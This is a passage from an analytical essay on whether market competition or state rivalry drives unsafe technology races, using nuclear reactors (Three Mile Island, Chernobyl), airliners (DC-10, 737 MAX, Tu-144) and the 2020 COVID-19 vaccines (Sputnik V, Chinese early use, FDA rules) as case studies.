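Congress abolished the AEC in January 1975. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over the development of nuclear power. The regulators no longer had a legal duty to promote the industry, but most of them had come from the AEC. A presidential commission in 1979 found traces of the AEC's promotional attitude in the NRC's practices. It is hard to tell whether separating the two jobs slowed deployment, because reactor orders were already collapsing as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

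The 1979 commission investigated an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March of that year a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and turned the flow down. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

The Three Mile Island reactor was a large one from the ordering boom and had been in commercial service for only three months. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, on a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there made a similar mistake before correcting it, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island. This suggests the industry was still learning to run large reactors and was slow to share what it learned. The argument over emergency cooling had also concentrated on the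 largest possible pipe break, while the Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by confusing instruments and poor training. The NRC says the accident led it to pay more attention to severe accidents and human factors.

The Three Mile Island accident is weak evidence that the price war made reactors unsafe. The plant was completed nearly a decade after receiving its construction permit, and its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, made none of the fixed-price offers of 1963 to 1966. Nobody has shown that competition led the company to leave out a safeguard that would have prevented the accident.

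### A reactor without a market

The Soviet Union made roughly the same jump in reactor size with its RBMK as American companies had made with theirs, even though no Soviet companies were competing for sales. The RBMK used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat, and its design grew out of reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Soviet factories could not make enough of the huge steel vessels that light-water reactors need, but builders could assemble an RBMK from smaller parts. The first one, near Leningrad, began producing power in 1973. It was designed for 1,000 megawatts, whereas the largest earlier Soviet power reactor of a similar kind had produced about 200.

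The RBMK had no Western-style containment building. Under some conditions, its chain reaction sped up as the cooling water boiled away, while in a light-water reactor it would slow down. The Leningrad reactor suffered partial fuel damage in 1975. Tests at another plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Soviet officials knew of these faults but did not correct them or explain them properly to operators at other plants.

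On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had let the reactor fall to low power and withdrawn most of its control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods added to a surge of power that destroyed the reactor. About 30 people died within a few months, and estimates of later cancer deaths are in the thousands.

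A government could therefore build large, poorly tested reactors and conceal their faults without market competition. But this does not show that rivalry with the United States caused the rush. The weapons programme supplied the design and the habit of secrecy, while production targets and a need for electricity seem to explain much of the hurry.

### State rivalry, the market and the brakes

The American case seems to fit the explanation that state rivalry weakened safety controls and market competition drove the rush to build. Fear of losing to the Soviet Union helped persuade Congress to combine the promotion of nuclear power with its regulation. Companies nevertheless remained cautious until General Electric and Westinghouse began undercutting each other. The timing test supports the claim about competition, because General Electric made its offer within months of Westinghouse's two sales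 and said at the time that it wanted to establish itself in the market.

The best objection is that the Cold War had little influence on safety decisions by the time restraint was needed. In 1971 the officials who hurried out the cooling rules were worried about electricity shortages, impatient members of Congress and the future of the breeder reactor. The following year, Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety adviser, proposed banning a type of small containment building that he thought unsafe. His colleague Joseph Hendrie liked the idea but replied that it could mean the end of nuclear power. Hendrie was worried about an industry the government had spent two decades building, and did not mention the Soviet Union.

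This objection seems largely right about the 1970s. State rivalry helps explain why the AEC had two conflicting jobs in 1954, but loyalty to the industry better explains why it kept both for twenty years. The hurry came from Congress as well as the market, since some members wanted to build reactors quickly in 1956, when few companies did.

The removal test is inconclusive here. General Electric and Westinghouse stopped offering fixed prices in 1966 and orders rose again the next year, but the two companies were still competing, and so were the two governments. The brakes test works unusually well because the AEC's internal papers and the hearings of 1972 and 1973 recorded what officials knew and why they went ahead. Those records also show that citizens' groups could force the AEC to hear its own experts' doubts, whereas Soviet citizens had no such hearing before Chernobyl.

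## Airliners: the DC-10, the 737 MAX and the Tu-144

Companies have raced to sell airliners, and states have raced to fly the first supersonic one. The technology and the possible accidents are similar in both races, so comparing airliners is fairer than comparing a bomb with a power station. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX had commercial rivals. The Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, competed with Concorde, which the British and French governments paid for.

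### The DC-10's cargo door

In the late 1960s, American airlines wanted a wide-bodied plane smaller than Boeing's 747. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each designed one with three engines, and the two were so alike that price and delivery date mattered a great deal. The DC-10 first flew in August 1970, less than three months before Lockheed's L-1011, and began carrying passengers a year later. The L-1011 did not follow until April 1972 because Rolls-Royce, which made its engines, had gone bankrupt.

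The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the plane pushed it open. Electric motors held it shut by turning hooks around bars on the door frame. A baggage handler then pulled down a handle, which slid pins behind the hooks and closed a small vent. If the hooks had not turned far enough, the pins were supposed to hit them and stop the handle. The vent would then stay open, so the plane could not build up pressure. But the rods between the handle and the pins were so weak that a hard push could bend them. The handle then closed, the vent shut and the warning light in the cockpit went out, even though the door was not locked.

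If the door blew out, the air in the hold escaped at once, while the air in the cabin above still pressed down on the floor. A pressure difference of 0.3 atmospheres, for example, puts about three tonnes on each square metre. The cables that controlled the tail ran through the floor, so a collapse could leave the pilots unable to steer. During a ground test in May 1970, a door burst open and part of a floor collapsed, and McDonnell Douglas responded mainly by adding the vent.

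On 12 June 1972 a door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor gave way and damaged the controls, but the captain had practised in a simulator how to steer with the engines, and he landed at Detroit with all 67 people alive. The plane was mostly empty, so the floor had less weight to hold up.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents but cannot make rules. Its two recommendations, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, were a handle that could not close unless the pins were fully in place and a floor that could survive a sudden loss of pressure in the hold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make rules, and its western office had already begun work on a mandatory order, according to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019). But FAA head John Shaffer then spoke to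 Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's airliner division, and they made what people later called a gentlemen's agreement. The company would send airlines its own repair instructions, and the FAA would issue no order.

Dan Applegate was an engineering director at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, he warned his managers in a memorandum that more doors would come open over the next twenty years and that he expected this to destroy aircraft. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* says that Convair's managers decided it was not their job to tell McDonnell Douglas, which they were sure already knew. One of them argued that raising the problem might look like an admission that Convair should pay for the repairs. Fear of liability gave Convair a reason to keep quiet, although it can also make a company more careful.

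On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. About ten minutes later its radar trace split in two as the door fell away, according to *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary by the French accident investigator, BEA. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. According to Design News, McDonnell Douglas had finished building the plane three months after it issued the repair instructions. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had made the change to the door. The FAA made the repairs mandatory within days of the crash.

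The contest with Lockheed gave McDonnell Douglas a reason to hurry, but the evidence that it led to the faulty door is mostly circumstantial. A mandatory order would have publicised the fault while airlines were choosing between the two planes, but nobody has produced a record showing that Shaffer and McGowen avoided one for that reason. Lockheed faced the same competition and never lost an L-1011 to a faulty door. When the Rolls-Royce bankruptcy delayed Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas did not use its longer lead to replace a locking system that a strong baggage handler could defeat.

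### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The evidence is much better for the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European competitor, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that Boeing would probably build a new plane rather than put new engines on its own equivalent, the 737.

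American Airlines' decision to buy from Airbus changed Boeing's plans, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. American had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. On 20 July American announced an order for 260 Airbus planes and agreed to buy 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing planes were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that model, the 737 MAX, in August. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

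The pressure continued during development. Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from the retesting of the plane's electronics in 2012. In 2013 it rejected an engineer's request for a backup measure of airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators.

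The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and they knew about the crashes when they chose which of Boeing's documents to emphasise. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, more than five years after Boeing applied, so the programme was not rushed by the standards of the Ford Pinto. Competition from Airbus seems to have affected the plane's design more than its schedule. Boeing updated a design from the 1960s because that was quicker and cheaper, and airlines could use the plane without much new training.

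Boeing had the money to be careful, despite competition from Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites research showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. That is more than six times the estimated saving from not designing a new plane. Some of the pressure to cut costs therefore came from a wish to reward shareholders, and Boeing might have felt that pressure even with a weaker competitor.

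### One sensor

The MAX's engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This tended to push the nose up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

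Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in sharp turns at high speed, and only if a second kind of sensor also detected strong acceleration. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the second check no longer applied. It also raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about half of the travel available. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later. The plane had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

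Boeing seems to have accepted a single sensor because it rated a false activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". Under the certification guidelines, a fault with major effects may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one sensor was reliable enough to meet that limit. A fault with catastrophic effects may occur only about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing gave the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

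If 400 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 1.2 million hours in total. At the rate allowed for a major fault, MCAS could wrongly activate 12 times a year across that fleet. At the rate allowed for a catastrophic fault, it would do so about once in 800 years. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have made false activations much rarer. If each sensor failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

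Boeing had evidence that its assumption about pilots was wrong. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. The committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement, while both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had complied with the rules. The disagreement depends largely on how the fault is rated, because a design that is acceptable for a major fault breaks the rules if the fault can be catastrophic.

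### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. In June 2013 Boeing employees therefore planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

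In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. One of these employees agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Another asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could activate MCAS. Four knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In some cases, not telling the FAA broke no rule. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees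 who replied said they felt undue pressure.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew should cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. But the captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same plane, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

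On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave false readings shortly after take-off. By then Boeing had told airlines how to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew did so, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, the same number as the DC-10 crash near Paris.

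### The Tu-144

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly ordered a supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, months before Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, according to Klein's *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde*. A government decree then required the Tu-144 to fly in 1968, and it first took off on 31 December, the last day allowed. Concorde's builders had also planned to fly in 1968, but they postponed the flight several times to test components more thoroughly. Concorde first flew on 2 March 1969, according to Smithsonian Magazine. NOVA's *Supersonic Spies* presents the contest as a Cold War race to be first, which the Soviet Union won.

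At the Paris Air Show on 3 June 1973, a Tu-144 climbed steeply just after Concorde's display, levelled off violently, dived and broke up, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. The cause is uncertain, so the crash is weak evidence that the race made the Tu-144 unsafe. Klein says that French and Soviet inquests blamed the pilot, but a NOVA transcript reposted by Bell (1999) says the two governments announced that they could not determine the cause. The programme suggests that the pilot was avoiding a French fighter sent to photograph his plane, and some of the Tu-144's designers blamed its structure.

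The plane's later history is stronger evidence. In 1976 a test airframe cracked at 70 per cent of the load it was meant to withstand. The Soviet authorities still certified the plane on 29 October 1977, and Aeroflot, the state airline, began passenger flights three days later. Officials had timed the service for the sixtieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, just as Soviet leaders had wanted a success in space for the fiftieth. In its first 181 hours of freight and passenger service, the Tu-144 had more than 226 failures, or over one an hour. One pilot recalled that seven or eight systems had failed before a flight in January 1978, but officials let it go ahead because foreign journalists were on board and cancelling would have been embarrassing.

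On 23 May 1978 a newer version of the Tu-144 caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Aeroflot ended passenger service on 1 June, after seven months and 55 passenger flights. The plane had carried passengers only once a week, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, a route on which Aeroflot had no competitor. Soviet officials had hoped to sell the plane abroad, but no foreign airline bought it. Prestige explains the hurry much better than the prospect of sales does.

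Concorde shows that governments competing for prestige can also be careful. It flew more than 5,000 hours of tests before it carried passengers, while the Tu-144 flew about 2,300. British and French authorities had to certify Concorde, and the airlines flying it needed permission to land in other countries. Its builders also hoped to sell it to foreign airlines, which gave them a commercial reason for caution that mattered less to the Tu-144's designers.

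### Flying became safer despite competition

Commercial flying became far safer while manufacturers and airlines competed fiercely, which is the best evidence against blaming markets as such. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger boarding a plane between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was about 39 times lower, at 1 in 13.7 million, even though that period includes both MAX crashes.

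IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 6 million. A single year's figures can mislead because crashes are so rare. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people, more than the 244 who died on board airliners in all of 2024.

The accident rate kept falling even as competition increased. In 1978 the United States began letting its airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. New airlines entered the market, and some old ones went bankrupt. Competition may still have harmed safety somewhat, since the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents.

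Common rules are one reason competition did not make flying more dangerous. A manufacturer cannot win customers by selling an uncertified airliner, because airlines may not fly passengers in it. Certification works like the minimum safety level in the race models, which stops a follower from overtaking by taking more risk. The rules can also reach foreign companies, because regulators can bar their planes from landing. For example, the European Union barred Lion Air from flying to its member states between 2007 and 2016.

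Public investigations let every manufacturer learn from a competitor's accident. Investigators can also criticise the regulator, because they usually work for a separate agency. In February 1989 a cargo door came off a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and nine people died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, investigators examined the door after it was recovered from the ocean floor and concluded that an electrical fault had probably opened the latches. The NTSB also blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after an earlier incident. No other company then sold an airliner as large as the 747, so even a manufacturer without a close rival could be slow to fix a dangerous door.

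Crashes are also expensive, and customers notice them. Boeing put the cost of the MAX crisis at almost $19 billion by January 2020. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which would make that cost equal to the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 planes. In 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Airlines lose money too when they cannot use their planes. It is much harder to trace a cancer to fallout from a bomb test, and the victims of the Trinity test were not customers who could buy from someone else.

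Better engines, simulators and collision warnings also made flying safer, and some of these improvements would probably have come without competition. So the long fall in accidents doesn't prove that competition makes flying safe. But it shows that companies can compete for decades without flying becoming less safe overall, at least when these protections work.

In both commercial cases, the protections failed because people who knew about the danger did not disclose it or did not act on it. After the Windsor accident, the NTSB told the FAA how to fix the DC-10, but the FAA did not require the repairs. Convair did not pass on Applegate's warning, so airlines could not respond to it. With the MAX, Boeing employees evaluated much of the design, and pilots did not know MCAS existed.

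Neither regulation nor investor pressure grounded the MAX after its first crash. The FAA estimated in December 2018 that the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it, but let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing's shares rose from $383 a few weeks before the first crash to $440 just before the second, so investors were not yet punishing the company. After the second crash, regulators in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

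### What the tests show

The timing test gives its clearest result for the MAX, because Boeing reversed its plan within months of a competitor's launch and within weeks of a major customer's order. It only weakly supports blaming competition from Lockheed for the DC-10's door, because the strongest evidence concerns events after the plane entered service.

The removal test suggests that the wish to beat Concorde does not explain all of the Soviet hurry with the Tu-144. The Tu-144 had flown first, in 1968, and Concorde had begun regular passenger service in January 1976, so Soviet officials had no important first left to win when they rushed passengers onto the Tu-144 in November 1977. They may still have wanted to keep up with the West, but the anniversary explains the date better.

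Market competition and state rivalry each produced aircraft with serious faults, so neither is necessary for a dangerous rush. The death tolls do not show which is worse, because the DC-10 and the MAX carried far more passengers than the Tu-144. The Tu-144 was probably the least safe of the three, judging by its failures per hour, though Soviet designers also had poorer materials and electronics. The contrast with Concorde suggests that outside approval mattered at least as much as whether the rival was a company or a state.

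The brakes test points mainly to the FAA's closeness to the companies it regulated. The direct evidence concerns its deference to industry. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff from 2020, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49 per cent of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much certification work to industry. FAA officials may also have wanted to help an American company against a foreign one, since Boeing is one of America's largest exporters and European governments helped to finance Airbus, but the direct evidence is not about that motive.

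## COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

In 2020 companies and governments raced to produce vaccines against the same new disease. Russia and China started vaccinating people before finishing the large trials that regulators normally require, while American and European companies waited for the results. The case is unusually close to a controlled comparison because the year, the disease and the general type of technology were the same. But the competitors had very different regulators, and the epidemic gave all of them a reason to hurry regardless of what their rivals did.

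### What a large trial adds

Researchers usually test a vaccine on people in three phases. In phase I they give it to a few dozen people and look for obvious harm. In phase II they give it to a few hundred, to choose the dose and check that it provokes an immune response. In phase III they enrol thousands, give some of them a placebo, and wait to see how many in each group catch the disease.

A small trial can't show whether a vaccine prevents illness, because too few participants would fall ill even without it. In the large trial of Sputnik V, the Russian vaccine, about 1.3 per cent of the placebo group caught COVID-19. At that rate, one would expect a single case among 76 unvaccinated people, so a trial of that size could barely distinguish a perfect vaccine from a useless one.

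Small trials also miss rare harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 1,000, the chance that none of 76 volunteers is injured is 0.999^76, or about 93 per cent. With 15,000 vaccinated people, that chance is practically zero. Even a trial of that size would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots at very roughly that rate, and doctors recognised the problem only in 2021, after millions of people had received it.

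### Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine. Tests on people had begun less than two months earlier, Tétrault-Farber and Soldatkin reported for Reuters. The evidence came from two trials of 38 people each, and according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*, a review of the leading candidates, the results were not published until 4 September. The developers began assigning people to groups for the large trial on 7 September (Collins, 2021, *Russian Sputnik vaccine reports 91% efficacy at 21 days*).

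A trade body representing the world's biggest drug companies in Russia had asked the health ministry to delay approving the vaccine, because phase III trials provide most of the evidence about side effects in people with weakened immunity or other illnesses. But according to *Russia's corona diplomacy and geoeconomic competition* (Saari, 2021), the Gamaleya Institute, which developed the vaccine, was affiliated with the ministry, which approved it. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

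The clearest sign that prestige mattered is the name Sputnik V, which Russian officials chose to recall the first satellite. They also compared the vaccine's approval to their country's success in the space race. Saari argues that winning seemed to be an end in itself. She suggests that Russia may have been more determined to be first this time because no other country had licensed Gamaleya's earlier vaccines against Ebola and MERS. Köremezli, in *Moscow’s Strategic Narrative and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes the vaccine as part of an effort to present Russia as a responsible great power. Both rely on what Russian leaders did and said in public, which is weaker evidence of motive than the tape of Kennedy telling NASA's leaders why he wanted to reach the Moon.

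The Russian programme was also partly commercial. Russia's sovereign wealth fund financed the vaccine, and on the day of the approval its head, Kirill Dmitriev, claimed to have foreign requests for a billion doses. Carnegie Endowment (2021) judges that later export deals enriched the fund and various middlemen, and probably raised Dmitriev's standing in the Kremlin.

The emergency explains why Russia developed a vaccine as fast as it could, but prestige and exports better explain why it approved one in August. Russia had the fourth highest number of recorded cases in the world, and officials hoped a vaccine would let the economy reopen. But Michigan Public (2020) reported that official case numbers had been falling for weeks. Approval in August also couldn't protect many people quickly, because one of the companies due to make the vaccine expected mass production only by the end of the year,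 and by then the large trial had produced its first results.

Other governments also took pride in their vaccines. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2021) mentions that Britain liked to stress its part in the AstraZeneca vaccine and that America was proud of its research spending. But neither country began vaccinating the public before it had phase III results.

### China's early vaccinations

China approved a vaccine before Russia did, and with less publicity. On 25 June 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, approved one for use in soldiers for one year. CanSino Biologics, a company listed in Hong Kong, had developed it with the military's own researchers at the Academy of Military Science. CanSino declined to say whether soldiers could refuse it, according to The Jakarta Post (2020).

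On 22 July the Chinese government began offering vaccines still in trials to medical staff, border officials and other groups. Fortune (2020) reported that by November nearly a million people had received one of two vaccines from the state-owned company Sinopharm, which had not finished its final trials.

Chinese law allows urgent use of COVID-19 vaccines during a "particularly severe public health emergency", according to Global Times' *China launched urgent use of COVID-19 vaccines in July* (2020). Zheng Zhongwei, the official in charge, said the government had prepared consent forms, monitoring for side effects and compensation, according to Pan's *China approves emergency usage of COVID-19 vaccines, official says* (2020). Both reports come from Chinese state media. Chinese companies ran their large trials abroad partly because China had few infections by that summer. Most people in China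 would therefore have lost little by waiting, but the case for vaccinating border staff and people working overseas was stronger because they were more likely to be exposed to the virus.

The evidence that prestige drove these first decisions is weak. China did not announce its July programme until a month after it began, 11 days after Putin had claimed to be first. A government seeking prestige would be unlikely to keep it quiet. China later used its vaccines to win influence. In September the United Arab Emirates became the first foreign country to authorise a Chinese vaccine before the end of its trials, and by early May 2021 China had delivered 75.8 million doses to Latin America, compared with Russia's 8.7 million, by Saari's figures. But this does not show that China started vaccinating people to gain influence.

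### The companies' pledge

More than 100 vaccines were in development by August 2020, and the first company to sell one could expect enormous revenue and publicity. Yet on 8 September, in a statement published by Pfizer, the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase III trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

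They had commercial reasons for this. Healthy people will only take a vaccine they trust, and Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge* describes how talk of approval before the November presidential election was undermining that trust. A week earlier, the heads of seven other drug companies had written an open letter against letting politics influence the decision, according to Dyer (2020).

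The pledge is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it looks. It refers repeatedly to the standards of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, which already expected phase III evidence. The companies were promising not to apply without that evidence, but the FDA would probably have turned them down anyway. They could also still apply before the planned end of their trials if the early results were good enough. The promise would have mattered most if the president had overruled the FDA and invited them to apply.

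### How Operation Warp Speed changed the incentives

The American government paid for much of the vaccine effort through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, so this was never a pure market. In July 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion, provided the FDA authorised the vaccine. In August it ordered another 100 million from Moderna, whose research it was already funding. A federal declaration had also protected vaccine makers from almost all lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct.

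The orders made finishing first less important, since a company that finished a month after its rival still had a buyer. But the legal protection made rushing less risky for companies by reducing what they would lose if their vaccines hurt people.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects on enmity, as defined in the race models. Suppose a company values coming first at 100, coming second at 20, and selling a harmful vaccine at −100 because of lawsuits. Its enmity is (100 − 20)/(100 + 100) = 0.4. A guaranteed order raises the value of coming second to 80 and cuts enmity to 20/200 = 0.1. Protection from lawsuits then raises the value of selling a harmful vaccine to 0, which raises enmity to 20/100 = 0.2. With these numbers, the company is still less tempted to skimp on safety than it was at the start, but a smaller order or a larger initial threat of lawsuits could reverse the result.

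Public money also let companies hurry in ways that did not endanger patients. They could manufacture doses while the trials were still running and, if the vaccine failed, throw them away at taxpayers' expense.

### The two-month rule

In the autumn of 2020 the FDA wanted companies to follow trial participants for a median of two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. According to GBH (2020), the FDA also asked for at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, so that the trials would provide some evidence about serious illness.

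The rule made approval before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Half the participants would have needed their second dose by about 3 September. Pfizer began its large trial on 27 July and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so it would have had to enrol half its participants in the first 17 days.

White House officials held up the FDA's vaccine approval guidelines. KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*, which summarises New York Times reporting, names chief of staff Mark Meadows among them. They argued that the guidelines could delay vaccines unreasonably, according to the Associated Press (2020), although two officials told reporters that the guidelines had only been going through normal review.

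On 6 October the FDA bypassed the White House by publishing the criteria online in a briefing document for its outside advisers. The White House approved the guidelines shortly afterwards. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, said the companies already knew what he expected (Medical Xpress, 2020). President Donald Trump complained on Twitter, without mentioning Russia or China, that the rules made it harder to approve a vaccine before Election Day, and called them "just another political hit job" (Roll Call, 2020).

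Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November, six days after the vote, that their vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, based on a first analysis of 94 cases of COVID-19. They had planned to look at the results after 32 cases, but dropped that step after talking to the FDA. Trump accused the FDA of holding back good news until he had lost. Even with earlier results, the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine by the election, because Pfizer did not have two months of safety data until the third week of November. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December.

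Delaying a vaccine during an epidemic, unlike delaying an airliner, leaves people exposed to the disease. By mid-November, more than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, and a few weeks' delay may have led to some additional deaths even though the first doses were scarce. The FDA bet that a vaccine people distrusted, or one with a harm the agency had missed, would do more harm than the delay.

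### How well Sputnik V worked

The developers of Sputnik V published interim results from their large trial in February 2021. *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* repeats their figures of 16 COVID-19 cases among 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 among 4,902 people in the placebo group. The disease was about a twelfth as common among the vaccinated, and the developers put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 per cent.

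Outside scientists could not check the interim trial results for Sputnik V. Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) complained in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V* that the developers had ignored requests for the raw data and would share it only with the approval of a "security department". Ten days after the trial began, the developers had also changed its main measure from efficacy after the first dose to efficacy after the second. Some of the published totals did not add up. The developers replied that their reporting met regulatory standards.

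The results were also strangely uniform, with efficacy between 90.0 and 92.7 per cent in all five age groups. If the 78 cases were spread evenly, each group would have about 16, perhaps three of them among vaccinated people. One more or one fewer vaccinated case would shift a group's efficacy by two or three percentage points, so chance alone should have made the figures vary more. Kyle Sheldrick, an Australian researcher who led a separate analysis, told Chemistry World that such a pattern "just doesn't happen in real data". His team estimated that fewer than one trial in 1,000 would produce it.

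The Moscow Times' *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data* describes further discrepancies, found in a confidential report by the developers. For example, the report gives the number of people assigned to groups by 24 November 2020 as both 21,977 and 22,022. The missing 45 people could matter because the whole result depends on 78 cases. But the three experts who reviewed the document for the newspaper had all signed the letter by Bucci and colleagues, so their review is not independent of that letter.

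Data from outside Russia are more reassuring. *Nationwide effectiveness of five SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in Hungary* (2021) covers 3.7 million Hungarians who received one of five vaccines. Sputnik V was 85.7 per cent effective against infection and at least 95 per cent effective against death in every age group, according to *Comparative immunogenicity and safety of Gam-COVID-Vac and Sinopharm BBIBP-CorV vaccines*. Sinopharm's vaccine was 68.7 per cent effective against infection. The study did not assign vaccines at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The Hungarian government also had an interest in defending its decision to buy Russian and Chinese vaccines, and Hungary Today reports that a minister commissioned the research and that the country's chief medical officer was one of its authors. Sputnik V probably worked well, but nobody outside Russia can confirm the 91.6 per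 cent figure.

### A premature decision with a good result

Russia's decision was still premature, judged by what officials could have known in August 2020. Peter Kremsner, a German doctor testing a vaccine for CureVac, called the approval reckless at the time. CureVac's own vaccine had also looked promising in small trials, but it was only 48 per cent effective in its large trial, below the 50 per cent the FDA wanted, and the company gave it up. A government that had approved both vaccines on their early results would have been right about Russia's and wrong about CureVac's, with no way of knowing that beforehand.

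A rushed approval can do damage even when the product is good. Vlassov (2021), a Russian epidemiologist, writes in *Sputnik V and Russia’s covid-19 vaccine race* that 70 to 80 per cent of people in some Russian groups were unsure about vaccination or did not plan to get vaccinated. The early approval may have contributed, though distrust of vaccines has many causes and was common elsewhere.

### Whether the rival or the regulator made the difference

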